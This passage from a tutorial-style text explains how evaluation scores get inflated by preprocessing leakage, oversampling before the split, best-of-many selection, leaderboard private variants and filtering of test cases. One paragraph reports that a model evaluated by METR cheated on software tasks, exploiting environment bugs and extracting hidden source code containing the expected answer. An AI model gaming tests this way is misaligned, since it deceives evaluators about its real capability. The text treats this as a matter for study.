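With 20 categories, 20 training cases and no noise, cross-validation gives an estimated error of 0.36 when the true error is 0.72. With noise of σ = 1.5, it overestimates the error by 0.45, because predicting from one noisy outcome is worse than predicting zero. With 100 training cases and no noise, it underestimates the error by only 0.03, because few categories are still rare.

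An error of this size can change which model a team chooses. In the noise-free example with 20 cases, a team would choose the category model, which appears to have an error of 0.36, over a competing model with a true error of 0.5, even though the category model's true error is higher. Moscovich and Rosset measured a milder version of this effect with the lasso, a form of linear regression that shrinks weights towards zero. They used ten-fold cross-validation to choose how strongly to shrink the weights, rescaling the features either on all the cases or inside each training fold. The models chosen after rescaling on all the cases had a slightly higher true error on average.

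### Measurements on real datasets

*A measure of the impact of CV incompleteness on prediction error estimation* (Hornung, Bernau and colleagues, 2015) examines preprocessing steps that use no labels in gene-expression and similar molecular data, where features far outnumber cases. Its measure is 1 − A/B, where A is the cross-validated error with the step run on all cases and B is the error with the step repeated in every training fold. A value of 0.1 means that running the step on all cases would make a 20% error appear as 18%.

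| Step run on all cases | Average value of the measure |
|---|---|
| Label-based feature selection (4 datasets) | 0.27–0.61 |
| Principal components, then random forest (20 datasets) | 0.04–0.11 |
| Principal components, then linear discriminant analysis (20 datasets) | 0–0.10 |
| Normalisation (12 datasets) | 0–0.006 |

Normalisation, which here means removing technical differences between patients' measurements, was harmless. Principal component analysis replaces the features with a few weighted sums that capture as much of the variation between cases as possible. Its average effect was weak, but in several settings the effect was above 0.2 for a fair number of datasets. In preliminary tests on fewer datasets, variance filters and filling in missing values had a negligible effect.

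Principal components are riskier than centring. With 4,096 activations per transcript, 99 components are enough to reproduce all 100 centred transcripts exactly, including the test ones, but a new transcript will have a part that they cannot reproduce. Even the first few components are biased towards the test cases, because those cases helped to determine them.

Hornung and colleagues set their measure to zero whenever the leaky error was the higher of the two, a case they considered unlikely. But that case occurred in the variance-filter simulations, so their zeros could conceal some pessimistic bias. Moscovich and Rosset add that the measure compares two differently prepared models rather than comparing one model's reported error with its true error.

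Across ordinary benchmarks the effect is very small. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compares leaky and correct cross-validation on 2,047 two-class datasets. Normalising, computing principal components, removing outliers, encoding categories or binning values on all the cases raised the AUROC by less than 0.005. A chain of several steps lowered it by about 0.007. A published score is therefore unlikely to be badly wrong only because someone standardised a few well-behaved variables before splitting the data. The results are less reassuring for a set of 100 cases with thousands of features or many rare categories, because averages over thousands of benchmarks can hide large errors in such sets.

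### Oversampling before the split

Oversampling uses the labels, so it differs from the steps above, though it is often listed with them. When one class is rare, some classifiers learn mostly from the common one, so analysts add artificial cases of the rare class. The best-known method, SMOTE, picks a rare case, finds similar cases of the same class, and creates new points on the lines between them. If the analyst does this before splitting the data, the training set will contain artificial cases made from test cases and carrying their labels, and some artificial cases will end up in the test set.

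Unlike the label-blind steps, oversampling before the split can produce a nearly perfect score from pure noise, even with a large sample. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) generated 10,000 random points with five features and labelled a random tenth of them positive. When they oversampled with SMOTE before the split, the AUROC was 0.95. It was 0.48 when they oversampled after the split and 0.49 without oversampling.

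Vandewiele and colleagues then turned to a public database of electrical recordings from the uterus, which researchers use to predict premature birth. It holds 300 recordings, 262 from pregnancies that went to term and 38 from pregnancies that ended early. They found 24 machine-learning studies that used it, many with nearly perfect results, and suspected that 11 had oversampled before splitting the data. They rebuilt all 11 and scored each method with oversampling before and after the split. The table covers the six studies that had published an AUROC for the whole database.

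| Classifier and oversampling method | Published AUROC | Rebuilt, oversampling before split | Rebuilt, oversampling after split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

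ADASYN is an oversampling method that creates more artificial cases where the classes are hard to separate. Across all 11 studies, the AUROC with oversampling after the split was between 0.47 and 0.62. With 38 premature births, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05, so most of these methods are indistinguishable from guessing.

Some papers left out details, so the rebuilt versions are not exact copies. Vandewiele and colleagues filled the gaps as favourably as they could, but came close to the published scores only when they oversampled before the split. Oversampling itself isn't the problem, since it raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.11 compared with no oversampling when they applied it only to the training folds.

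A team working with text could make the same mistake without SMOTE. If it had only ten dishonest transcripts and had a language model write nine paraphrases of each, a random split would put paraphrases of the same transcript on both sides.

### Centring a test set on its own mean

Suppose the team wants to test its finished probe on transcripts from another source. The new transcripts are longer, which shifts all their activations, so the old threshold no longer fits. The team could subtract the new set's mean from its activations. This uses no labels and leaves the training data unchanged. If the shift is the same for every transcript, subtracting the mean removes it completely.

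But the mean of the test set depends on how many of its answers are dishonest. Say the probe's scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and dishonest answers score 2 points higher on average. If half the test set is dishonest, centring puts the mean honest score at −1 and the mean dishonest score at +1, so a threshold of zero gives a sensitivity of 84% and a false-positive rate of 16%. If only 1% is dishonest, the means move to −0.02 and +1.98, and the same threshold flags about 49% of honest answers.

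The test result therefore holds only for batches with about the same class balance as the test set. The AUROC within one batch doesn't reveal the problem, because subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change their order.

A detector that scores one answer at a time has a batch of one transcript. The batch mean is then the transcript itself, so every centred activation is zero and every answer gets the same score. Hornung and colleagues call preparing test data separately from training data "completely infeasible" for patients examined one at a time. They say it can help when outside data differ greatly from the training data, but warn that it adds error when the test set is small. Even with a large batch, a variance filter cannot be fitted separately to the test data, because it might keep different features from the ones the predictor was trained on.

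### Fitting on the training folds and freezing the result

As with label-based selection, the team corrects the bias by repeating every step inside each training fold. It fits each transformation on the 80 training transcripts and stores the result, such as the means and standard deviations, the values used to fill gaps, the component weights, or the list of categories to merge. It then applies the stored transformation to the 20 test transcripts without refitting. It adds any artificial cases only to the training transcripts. The final probe uses the transformation fitted on all 100 transcripts. Steps that treat each case separately, such as taking the logarithm of a value, can stay outside the folds because no case affects another.

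To check the result, the team can delete the test fold from the raw data and rerun the training. The stored transformation and the probe's weights should be exactly the same. The team can also score a test transcript alone and then together with the others. If its score changes, the test batch is still affecting the scores.

Common software, such as the pipeline tools in the Python library scikit-learn, can repeat the preprocessing in every fold automatically. But Moscovich and Rosset note that the user guide for LIBSVM, a widely used package for support vector machines, recommends scaling the whole dataset first. They also judged that seven of the 20 papers published in *Science* between January 2017 and July 2018 that used cross-validation or a similar split had preprocessed all the data before splitting it. They did not measure how much this changed the results, and they caution that they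 may have misread papers outside their own field. As with the inherited list of 70 genes, a team that receives data already scaled or filtered cannot redo those steps without the raw values.

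## Reporting the best of many configurations

Suppose the team now repeats its feature selection and preprocessing inside every fold. It still has to make other choices, such as which layer of the language model to probe and how strongly to penalise large weights. If it cross-validates several versions and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is biased upwards, even though each version's score is close to unbiased by itself.

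Each detector version's score reflects both its true performance and luck on the cases tested. When the team picks the highest score, it favours lucky versions as well as good ones. The luck doesn't carry over to new cases, so the winner does worse on them on average.

### The expected maximum of K scores

Take K configurations that are all equally good, with independent, normally distributed scores and a standard error of s. The highest score then exceeds the true value on average by

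**optimism = s · m(K) ≈ s · √(2 ln K)**

where m(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. The same square root appeared in the formula for the largest noise correlation, because picking the best of p noise features is the same problem. The approximation becomes accurate only slowly as K grows, and it is clearly too high for the numbers of configurations that most teams try. In the table, an s of 4 points corresponds to 80% accuracy on 100 cases.

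| Configurations | m(K) | √(2 ln K) | Optimism if s is 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 6.2 |
| 23 | 1.93 | 2.50 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 13.0 |

The first few alternatives matter most. Ten configurations add about 6 points, and another 990 add only about 7 more.

Suppose a team has 23 detectors, each with a true AUROC of 0.70, and tests them on 25 dishonest and 25 honest answers. The standard error of each AUROC is about 0.074. The best detector's measured AUROC will be about 0.70 + 1.93 × 0.074 = 0.84, while the rough formula would predict 0.89. The usual 95% interval around 0.84 runs from about 0.73 to 0.95, so it excludes the true value. Even if all 23 detectors were no better than chance, the best would have a measured AUROC of about 0.66.

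Real configurations are rarely independent, since they are tested on the same cases and tend to fail on the same ones. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the optimism is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, the best of the 23 detectors would score about 0.76. Trying 23 similar penalty strengths therefore inflates the best score much less than trying 23 unrelated methods.

Configurations also differ in quality. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true scores. The winner's score then exceeds the average true score by m(K) · √(τ² + s²), and a fraction s²/(τ² + s²) of this excess is optimism. If the 23 detectors have true AUROCs that average 0.70 with a τ of 0.05, the winner will score about 0.87 and have a true AUROC of about 0.75. The winner is better than the average detector, but its score still overstates its true AUROC by 0.12.

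### Choices that count as configurations

K counts every version that the team would have adopted if it had scored best on the reporting sample. For a detector like the team's, the choices include:

- the layer of the language model that supplies the activations;
- the probe's threshold;
- the prompt, such as an instruction that the team adds to each transcript before it records the activations;
- the regularisation, meaning the penalty on large weights;
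- the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training cases;
- the judge, a second language model that labels or grades the answers;
- the stopping point, the training step at which the team saves the probe.

These choices multiply. Eight layers, three prompts, four penalties and five seeds make 480 configurations, although many of them will have highly correlated scores.

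Choosing even a single threshold can inflate accuracy. If the team tries every threshold on its 100 transcripts and reports the best result, a useless detector will on average appear to be right about 56% of the time. Picking the best seed is clearly selecting for luck, since the team has no reason to expect one seed to beat another on new cases. The team can avoid this bias by reporting the average over seeds.

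The K configurations include abandoned attempts. If the team tries a prompt, sees a poor score and rewrites it, the discarded prompt still counts, even if the paper never mentions it.

### Tuning on noise and on real data

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the bias on simulated data, where the right answer was known. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 cases split evenly between two classes and 6,000 features of pure noise. Their first classifier assigned each case to the class with the nearer average, after shrinking both averages towards the overall one. They tried different amounts of shrinkage, kept the amount with the lowest ten-fold cross-validated error, and tested the resulting classifier on 20,000 new cases.

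The lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8% and was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets, although the true error was 50%. For a support vector machine with two tuned settings, the estimate averaged 41.7%, and the true error was again 50%. Varma and Simon had selected the support vector machine's features correctly inside every fold, so tuning alone produced the bias.

The binomial standard error for 40 cases is 7.9 points, so these results can be compared with the table. About ten independent configurations would produce a bias of 12.2 points, and about four would produce 8.3 points. The support vector machine's settings covered a wide grid, so most of its configurations must have been close to duplicates.

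Varma and Simon also give a simple argument for why the bias is so general. If each of k independent estimates is equally likely to fall above or below the true error, the lowest falls below it with probability 1 − (1/2)ᵏ, which is about 97% for k = 5.

The bias is usually much smaller on real data with a clear signal. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned a classifier's two settings on 13 public benchmarks, either once on all the data before ten-fold cross-validation or again inside every fold. Tuning once gave a lower error estimate on all 13, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, and the difference was more than twice its standard error on 11.

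The largest difference was on a breast cancer benchmark, where the error was 26.3% with tuning outside the folds and 27.5% with tuning inside. The four benchmarks with 200 or fewer training cases had four of the five largest differences. These differences are small compared with the 12 points on noise, but Cawley and Talbot point out that they are often as large as the differences between competing methods.

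A biased protocol can therefore make one classifier falsely appear better than others. Many earlier studies of the same benchmarks had tuned their settings on only the first five random splits, then used the median settings for every split. Cawley and Talbot found no significant difference between three classifiers under a fair protocol. When they evaluated one classifier with the median settings and the other two fairly, the first was significantly better.

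Part of this advantage came from reusing test cases, but some advantage remained in a simulation that used fresh cases for every training and test set. The median of five tuned settings is less noisy than any one of them, so the protocol evaluated a better-tuned classifier than a team with a single training set could build.

Searching too widely can also raise the reported score while making the chosen system worse on fresh cases. Cawley and Talbot tried giving each feature in a classifier its own scale setting instead of using one setting for all features. On a heart-disease benchmark with 13 features, the cross-validation criterion used for tuning improved, but the test error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. The flexible version could have reproduced the simple one by setting all the scales equal. It did worse because the tuning fitted chance patterns in the 170 training cases.

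### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation makes every choice again inside each training fold. The distinction behind it is old. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits Stone with being the first to separate cross-validation that chooses a model from cross-validation that assesses one. With 23 configurations and 100 transcripts, the team would:

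1. divide the transcripts into five outer folds of 20 and set one aside;
2. divide the other 80 into five inner folds of 16;
3. train each of the 23 configurations on four inner folds, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until every inner fold has been the test fold once;
4. choose the configuration with the best average inner score and retrain it on all 80 transcripts;
5. score that probe once on the 20 transcripts from step 1;
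6. repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other four outer folds, and report the result over all five;
7. run the inner search once more on all 100 transcripts to get the probe for actual use.

The inner scores are used only to choose a configuration. In simulations for models that predict a molecule's properties from its structure, *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty* found that the outer error was free of selection bias, while the inner error was "untrustworthy".

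The search might select layer 12 in one outer fold and layer 20 in another. So, as with feature selection inside the folds, the score evaluates the whole procedure, here a search of 23 configurations on 80 cases, rather than the final probe.

On their noise data, Varma and Simon obtained an average nested estimate of 54.2%, much closer to the true 50% than the 37.8% from ordinary tuning. On data with ten informative features, the nested estimate for the support vector machine was 35.3% and the true error 32.0%. They attribute both differences to training on 39 cases instead of 40, but that can't explain the result on noise, where the error is 50% at any training size. A more likely reason is that they left out one case at a time from two equal classes, so the training set always had one fewer case from the test case's class than from the other. This biases the classifier towards the wrong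 answer. Outer folds with equal numbers from each class avoid the problem.

The number of probes to train is K_o × (K_i × K + 1), where K_o and K_i are the numbers of outer and inner folds. Here that is 5 × (5 × 23 + 1) = 580, plus 116 for the final search. This takes little time for linear probes but may be impractical if each configuration requires fine-tuning a language model.

The statistical drawback is harder to avoid. The inner search chooses between probes trained on only 64 transcripts, using scores from 80, so the choice is noisy. The outer score has at least the ordinary sampling error of 100 cases, and Baygin and colleagues list higher variance among the method's disadvantages. Nested cross-validation corrects the average of the reported scores, but a single score can still be 8 points off.

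A team with very few cases may do better to search less. It could fix the layer and penalty in advance, using other data or published defaults, so that K is 1. It could also average the outputs of all 23 detectors instead of choosing one. Cawley and Talbot recommend similar measures for small datasets, including averaging over settings. If the team runs nested cross-validation on two kinds of classifier and reports only the better result, it has made another choice outside the folds.

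### Using one test set for years

Nested cross-validation works only for choices that a computer can repeat. It can't repeat months of decisions by people who saw earlier scores, or the decisions of other teams that published results on the same set.

These later choices can inflate a score more than picking the maximum does. Suppose someone submits 100 lists of random guesses for 100 transcripts, half of them dishonest. The best list will be right about 62% of the time. But if the submitter reverses every list that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 100, the vote will be right about 79% of the time. Its true accuracy on new transcripts is still 50%. Optimism from combining submissions grows at first roughly with √(K/n), much faster than the √(ln K/n) from picking the maximum.

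Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, proposed a way to limit this. The analysts can study the training set freely but have no direct access to the test set, which they call the holdout. They send each question, such as the accuracy of a new classifier, to a program that:

1. computes the answer on both the training set and the holdout;
2. returns the training answer if the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout;
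3. otherwise returns the holdout answer with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget;
4. stops answering when the budget runs out.

The random noise hides the effect of any single holdout case, so analysts can't gradually learn the individual labels. In one experiment, Dwork and colleagues used 10,000 training cases, 10,000 holdout cases and 10,000 features unrelated to the labels. An analyst who consulted an ordinary holdout while choosing 500 features reached an apparent accuracy of about 63%. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%.

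The method is a poor fit for 100 transcripts. Each transcript changes the accuracy by a full percentage point, so hiding its effect takes much more noise than in a set of 10,000, where one case changes the accuracy by only 0.01 points. Also, the training accuracy of a probe with 4,096 weights will nearly always be far above its holdout accuracy, so nearly every question will use up some of the budget.

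Later studies found that heavy reuse of large public test sets had done less harm than theory had allowed for. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Competitors see their scores on a public part of the test data throughout the competition, while a private part determines the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on the two parts and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This agrees with the ImageNet replication by Recht and colleagues, in which the ranking of the models hardly changed.

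This evidence doesn't carry over to small curated sets, mainly because they have more sampling error. The standard ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, so a model with 75% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points. The best of 1,000 equally good, independent models would score only about 0.6 points above its true accuracy by luck. On 100 cases, it would score about 14 points above. The majority vote that reached 79% on 100 transcripts would reach about 51% on 50,000.

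Real differences are also easier to detect on large test sets. If models differ by several points and the standard error is 0.2 points, the highest score nearly always belongs to one of the best models. On 100 cases, with a standard error of 4 points, luck has much more influence on which version scores highest.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

A recent dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models. Visitors enter a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better answer. The Bradley–Terry statistical model converts the votes into scores on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. For evenly matched models, the standard error is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

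Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated how companies test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, the team collected 5,864 comparisons and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release and ten from Google. Companies could test many variants and publish a score only for the one they chose to release.

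In their simulation, the variants' scores averaged 1,200, and the best of 20 was about 50 points higher. The paper's summary of findings gives a larger figure, about 100 points for ten variants. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the gain depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned critique, adds that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with luck, and that helping to find the best variant is part of a benchmark's job.

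The formula for configurations of unequal quality supports the operators here. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a total spread of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, luck accounts for only about 3 of the 50 points, and the rest reflects real differences in how much Arena voters like the variants. Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as bias, although most of it would remain if new voters judged the same variant.

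The two sides' estimates are closer when all the variants are identical. For 50 copies with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points using the √(2 ln K) approximation. Replacing the approximation with the exact m(50) of 2.25 gives about 14 points, and LMArena estimates about 11. For 27 identical variants, the exact calculation gives about 13 points.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, since two copies with intervals that wide would typically differ by about 12 points. But a company that always published the higher-scoring of two such copies would gain about 6 points on average from this noise, without improving the model.

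Companies may still gain an advantage from testing many variants, separate from optimism (R − C). Unlike a company with one submission, a company with 20 variants can choose the one that appeals most to Arena voters. LMArena says that every provider may test as many variants as its capacity allows, but Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories. The chosen variant is also better only for the people and prompts on the Arena, which may differ from those in actual use.

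In its first public reply, LMArena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this does not address cherry-picking, because companies can still choose which variant to release after seeing the scores.

A stronger defence is that votes keep arriving after the release. The company did not use these new votes to choose its variant, so they dilute the optimism in the score. If it chose the variant after 3,000 votes and all votes count equally, 3,000 new votes halve the optimism and 27,000 reduce it to a tenth. In its response, LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, scores would be marked as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. In the 3,000-vote example, 60% of the optimism would remain at that point if the old votes still counted.

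The leaderboard, now called Arena, still allows several private variants under the policy it updated in April 2026. It marks a released model's score as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes. Counting only votes cast after the release would remove the optimism completely. The team with 100 transcripts could do the same by fixing its configuration, writing new transcripts under the same instructions, and reporting the score on those alone.

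## Removing cases from the evaluation set

A team that fixes its configuration in advance can still change its score by changing which cases it includes. Suppose the team writes 200 new transcripts and drops 60 because its labellers found them ambiguous. The detector classifies 133 of the remaining 140 correctly, so the team reports an accuracy of 95%.

### Kept and dropped cases

The effect of dropping cases follows from a simple identity:

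**overall accuracy = share kept × accuracy on kept cases + share dropped × accuracy on dropped cases**

If the detector is right about 36 of the 60 dropped transcripts, or 60%, its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%. Dropping the ambiguous cases raised the score by 10.5 points, the share dropped (0.3) times the difference between the two accuracies (35 points). Dropping 60 transcripts at random would have left the expected score at 84.5% and increased only the sampling error.

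Often nobody scores the dropped cases. The detector could then have been wrong about all 60 or right about all 60, so its overall accuracy is between 133/200 = 66.5% and 193/200 = 96.5%. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of cases dropped. A Wilson interval for 133 out of 140 runs from 90.0% to 97.6%, but it accounts only for sampling error on unambiguous transcripts and excludes the true overall accuracy in this example.

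Assumptions can narrow the bounds. If the detector's accuracy on ambiguous transcripts is at least 50% and no higher than on clear ones, its overall accuracy is between 81.5% and 95%. A better option is to score a random sample of the dropped cases. Scoring 20 of the 60 estimates the detector's 60% accuracy on dropped cases with a standard error of roughly 10 points. Because these cases make up 30% of the full set, that adds only about 3 points of error to the overall score.

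The bounds are much wider for an AUROC because it is based on pairs of one positive and one negative case. If the team drops 30% of the positive cases and 30% of the negative ones, 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the original pairs remain. If the AUROC is 0.95 on the kept cases, it could therefore be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.98 on the full set.

A filter fixed in advance is part of curation. Fresh cases would go through the same filter, so the 10.5 points are not optimism (R − C). They belong to the shift gap (C − D) if ambiguous cases are as common in use as they were among the 200. But if the team tries several exclusion rules and reports the highest score, each rule counts as another configuration and also adds optimism.

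### What the filter depends on

A filter's effect depends mainly on the information it uses.

| Filter depends on | Example | Usual effect on the score | Legitimate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input | Dropping very long transcripts | Rises if the dropped inputs are harder, falls if they are easier | The team restricts its claim to the remaining inputs in advance |
| Annotator agreement | Dropping transcripts on which labellers disagree | Rises | The dropped labels are wrong, or no correct label exists |
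| A judge's verdict | Dropping answers that a second model does not rate as clearly dishonest | Rises if the judge and the detector rely on the same cues | The judge reviews every case without seeing the detector's output |
| The evaluated model's own answer | Dropping refusals or unreadable answers | Rises if most of the dropped answers would count as failures | An outside fault, such as a server failure, spoiled the run |

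Only the input filter can be applied when the detector is in use. A detector can measure a transcript's length and leave long ones unscored, so its users can rely on a claim about short transcripts. It cannot determine whether three labellers would have agreed about a new transcript. Diagnostic studies that include only clear-cut patients have the same problem, because a doctor does not know in advance which patients are clear-cut.

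Filtering on agreement removes many wrong labels, which would unfairly lower a perfect detector's score, but it also removes correctly labelled cases that are simply difficult. The two are hard to tell apart, so the team can ask another labeller to settle each dispute, then keep the cases that turn out to have a clear answer.

A judge's verdict can be the hardest of these filters to notice, because the dropped cases may never appear in the published dataset. Some deception datasets, for example, include only transcripts that a judge rates as deceptive. If the judge and the detector both respond to blatant wording, the filter removes the cases that the detector would have missed.

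### Non-answers and cheating

When a filter depends on the evaluated model's own answers, each model ends up with a different test set. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduces a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions from language models. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is truthful. The paper also reports how many answers are informative and how many are both truthful and informative. Readers can use these figures to calculate how much scores would change if uninformative answers were counted as failures or excluded.

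| Treatment of uninformative answers | GPT-3, 350 million weights | GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 175 billion weights, prompt encouraging truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as true if they assert nothing false | 37.0% | 20.4% | 58.1% |
| Leave them out | 19.5% | 18.6% | 33.8% |
| Count them as failures | 14.2% | 18.2% | 21.4% |

The small model is far ahead of the large one in the first row, about level in the second and behind in the third. Lin and colleagues report that larger models were less truthful but more informative. If a paper published only the middle row, readers would not see that the small model gave uninformative answers to 27% of the questions and the large one to about 2%.

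A recent evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, had a similar problem with cheating. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

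| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The first and last rows are like the two bounds in the identity, since they show the result if the model could have completed none or all of those tasks honestly. They are not strict bounds, because any cheating METR did not detect still counts as success in every row.

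Discarding the runs in which the model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on comparable ones where it did not cheat. If it cheated mostly when it could not find an honest solution, this assumption overstates its ability. Discarding the runs also left METR without data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon, which made the interval so wide that it was almost useless.

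METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Adversarial filtering and regression to the mean

Adversarial filtering keeps the cases that a chosen reference model gets wrong, so it lowers scores, whereas the filters described so far mostly raise them. Developers use it to make a benchmark harder once most models do well. For some over-refusal benchmarks, developers likewise start with harmless prompts and keep those that certain models refused to answer.

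Keeping only the questions that a reference model missed makes an evaluation set look harder than it is. Suppose the model answers each of 100 questions correctly with probability 0.5, and its attempts are independent. It misses about 50, and its score on those is zero by construction. If it answers those 50 again, it gets about 25 right, because they were no harder than the others. This is regression to the mean, which occurs because cases chosen for an extreme result owe part of that result to luck that doesn't carry over to a new attempt.

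Real questions differ in difficulty, so some of the failure does repeat. Let p be the reference model's probability of answering a given question correctly, with mean μ and variance Var(p) over all the questions. Its expected score when it retakes the questions it missed is

**μ − Var(p) / (1 − μ)**

If p is 0.9 for half the questions and 0.1 for the other half, μ is 0.5 and Var(p) is 0.16, so the model scores 18% on the second attempt, well below its usual 50% but well above zero.

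The same reasoning covers other models. If a second model has probability q for each question, with mean ν, its expected score on the questions that the reference model missed is

**ν − Cov(p, q) / (1 − μ)**

The covariance Cov(p, q) is large when the two models do well on the same questions. In the example, a second model with the same strengths as the reference model also drops from 50% to 18%. A model with the same strengths in milder form, such as 0.7 and 0.3, drops to 34%. A model that averages 50% but has strengths unrelated to the reference model's stays at 50%. Adversarial filtering can therefore give three equally good models very different scores, and it penalises those that most resemble the reference model.

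### Filtering with a related model

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 18 language models and four datasets. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

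Phang and colleagues used a filtering algorithm called AFLite. It takes the reference model's internal representation of each case, trains many weak classifiers on random parts of the training data, removes the cases that most of these classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the remaining cases. They changed the algorithm so that test cases had no influence on the classifiers. They also trained the models they evaluated separately from the versions they used for filtering, so any penalty for the reference model had to come from weaknesses that survived retraining.

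Stronger reference models produced harder test sets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest reference model, when guessing would give 33%. When the reference model and the evaluated model were fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, the evaluated model usually dropped several places in the ranking and never rose. The only models that did not drop were among the weakest, which had little or no room to fall.

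The rankings also changed from one reference model to another even when no base was shared. Phang and colleagues note that this may be mostly noise. On the hardest MNLI and SNLI sets, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few answers could move a model several places. Noise does not explain the shared-base effect, because it would have moved some models up.

The researchers found a similar pattern in ANLI, for which people wrote questions to fool a given model. In the two rounds written against RoBERTa-large, most models scored about as well as guessing, while RoBERTa-large itself scored clearly worse. This evidence is more limited, since only two of the models they tested had been targets in such datasets.

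Filtering with stronger models also left test sets on which human annotators agreed less. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI case, and the majority label counted as correct. The lower agreement could mean that the remaining cases are difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and Phang and colleagues could not tell which. They suggest collecting more labels for such cases instead of dropping them, and testing whether a model can predict the distribution of people's answers.

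TruthfulQA provides a small natural experiment on the same issue. Lin and colleagues wrote questions, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model and removed those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write another 380, which they did not test on the model. The table gives average truth scores, from 0 to 1. The scores for filtered questions are calculated from the other two columns.

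| Model (weights) | All 817 | 380 unfiltered | 437 filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (350 million) | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3 (1.3 billion) | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| GPT-3 (6.7 billion) | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion), the reference model | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The reference model does 14 points worse on the filtered questions, while the other four models do 5 points worse on average, so about 9 points of its deficit seem to come from being the reference model. The comparison is rough because the makers wrote the two groups of questions at different times, and because the smallest model also does 9 points worse on the filtered ones.

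Filtering may account for part of TruthfulQA's best-known result, that larger models were less truthful. On all 817 questions, the largest GPT-3 model scores below the second largest, but on the unfiltered questions it scores slightly higher, by a margin within sampling error. The filter may therefore have produced the last step of the downward trend. It did not produce the rest, since scores on the unfiltered questions still decline from 350 million to 6.7 billion weights. GPT-J and its smaller relatives, which Lin and colleagues did not use for filtering, show a similar decline. Rewording the questions also left the scores much the same, so odd phrasing alone does not explain the models' errors.

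### Filtering with a panel of models

A benchmark of questions about images suggests that filtering can lower scores a great deal and still keep the ranking almost intact. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, pooled 23,250 questions from 18 existing benchmarks and applied three filters in turn:

1. They gave five models the questions without the images, and removed 9,465 questions that the models got right more than half the time on average (80% for yes/no questions).
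2. They gave 12 models the remaining questions with the images, and removed 4,954 with an average accuracy above 90%.
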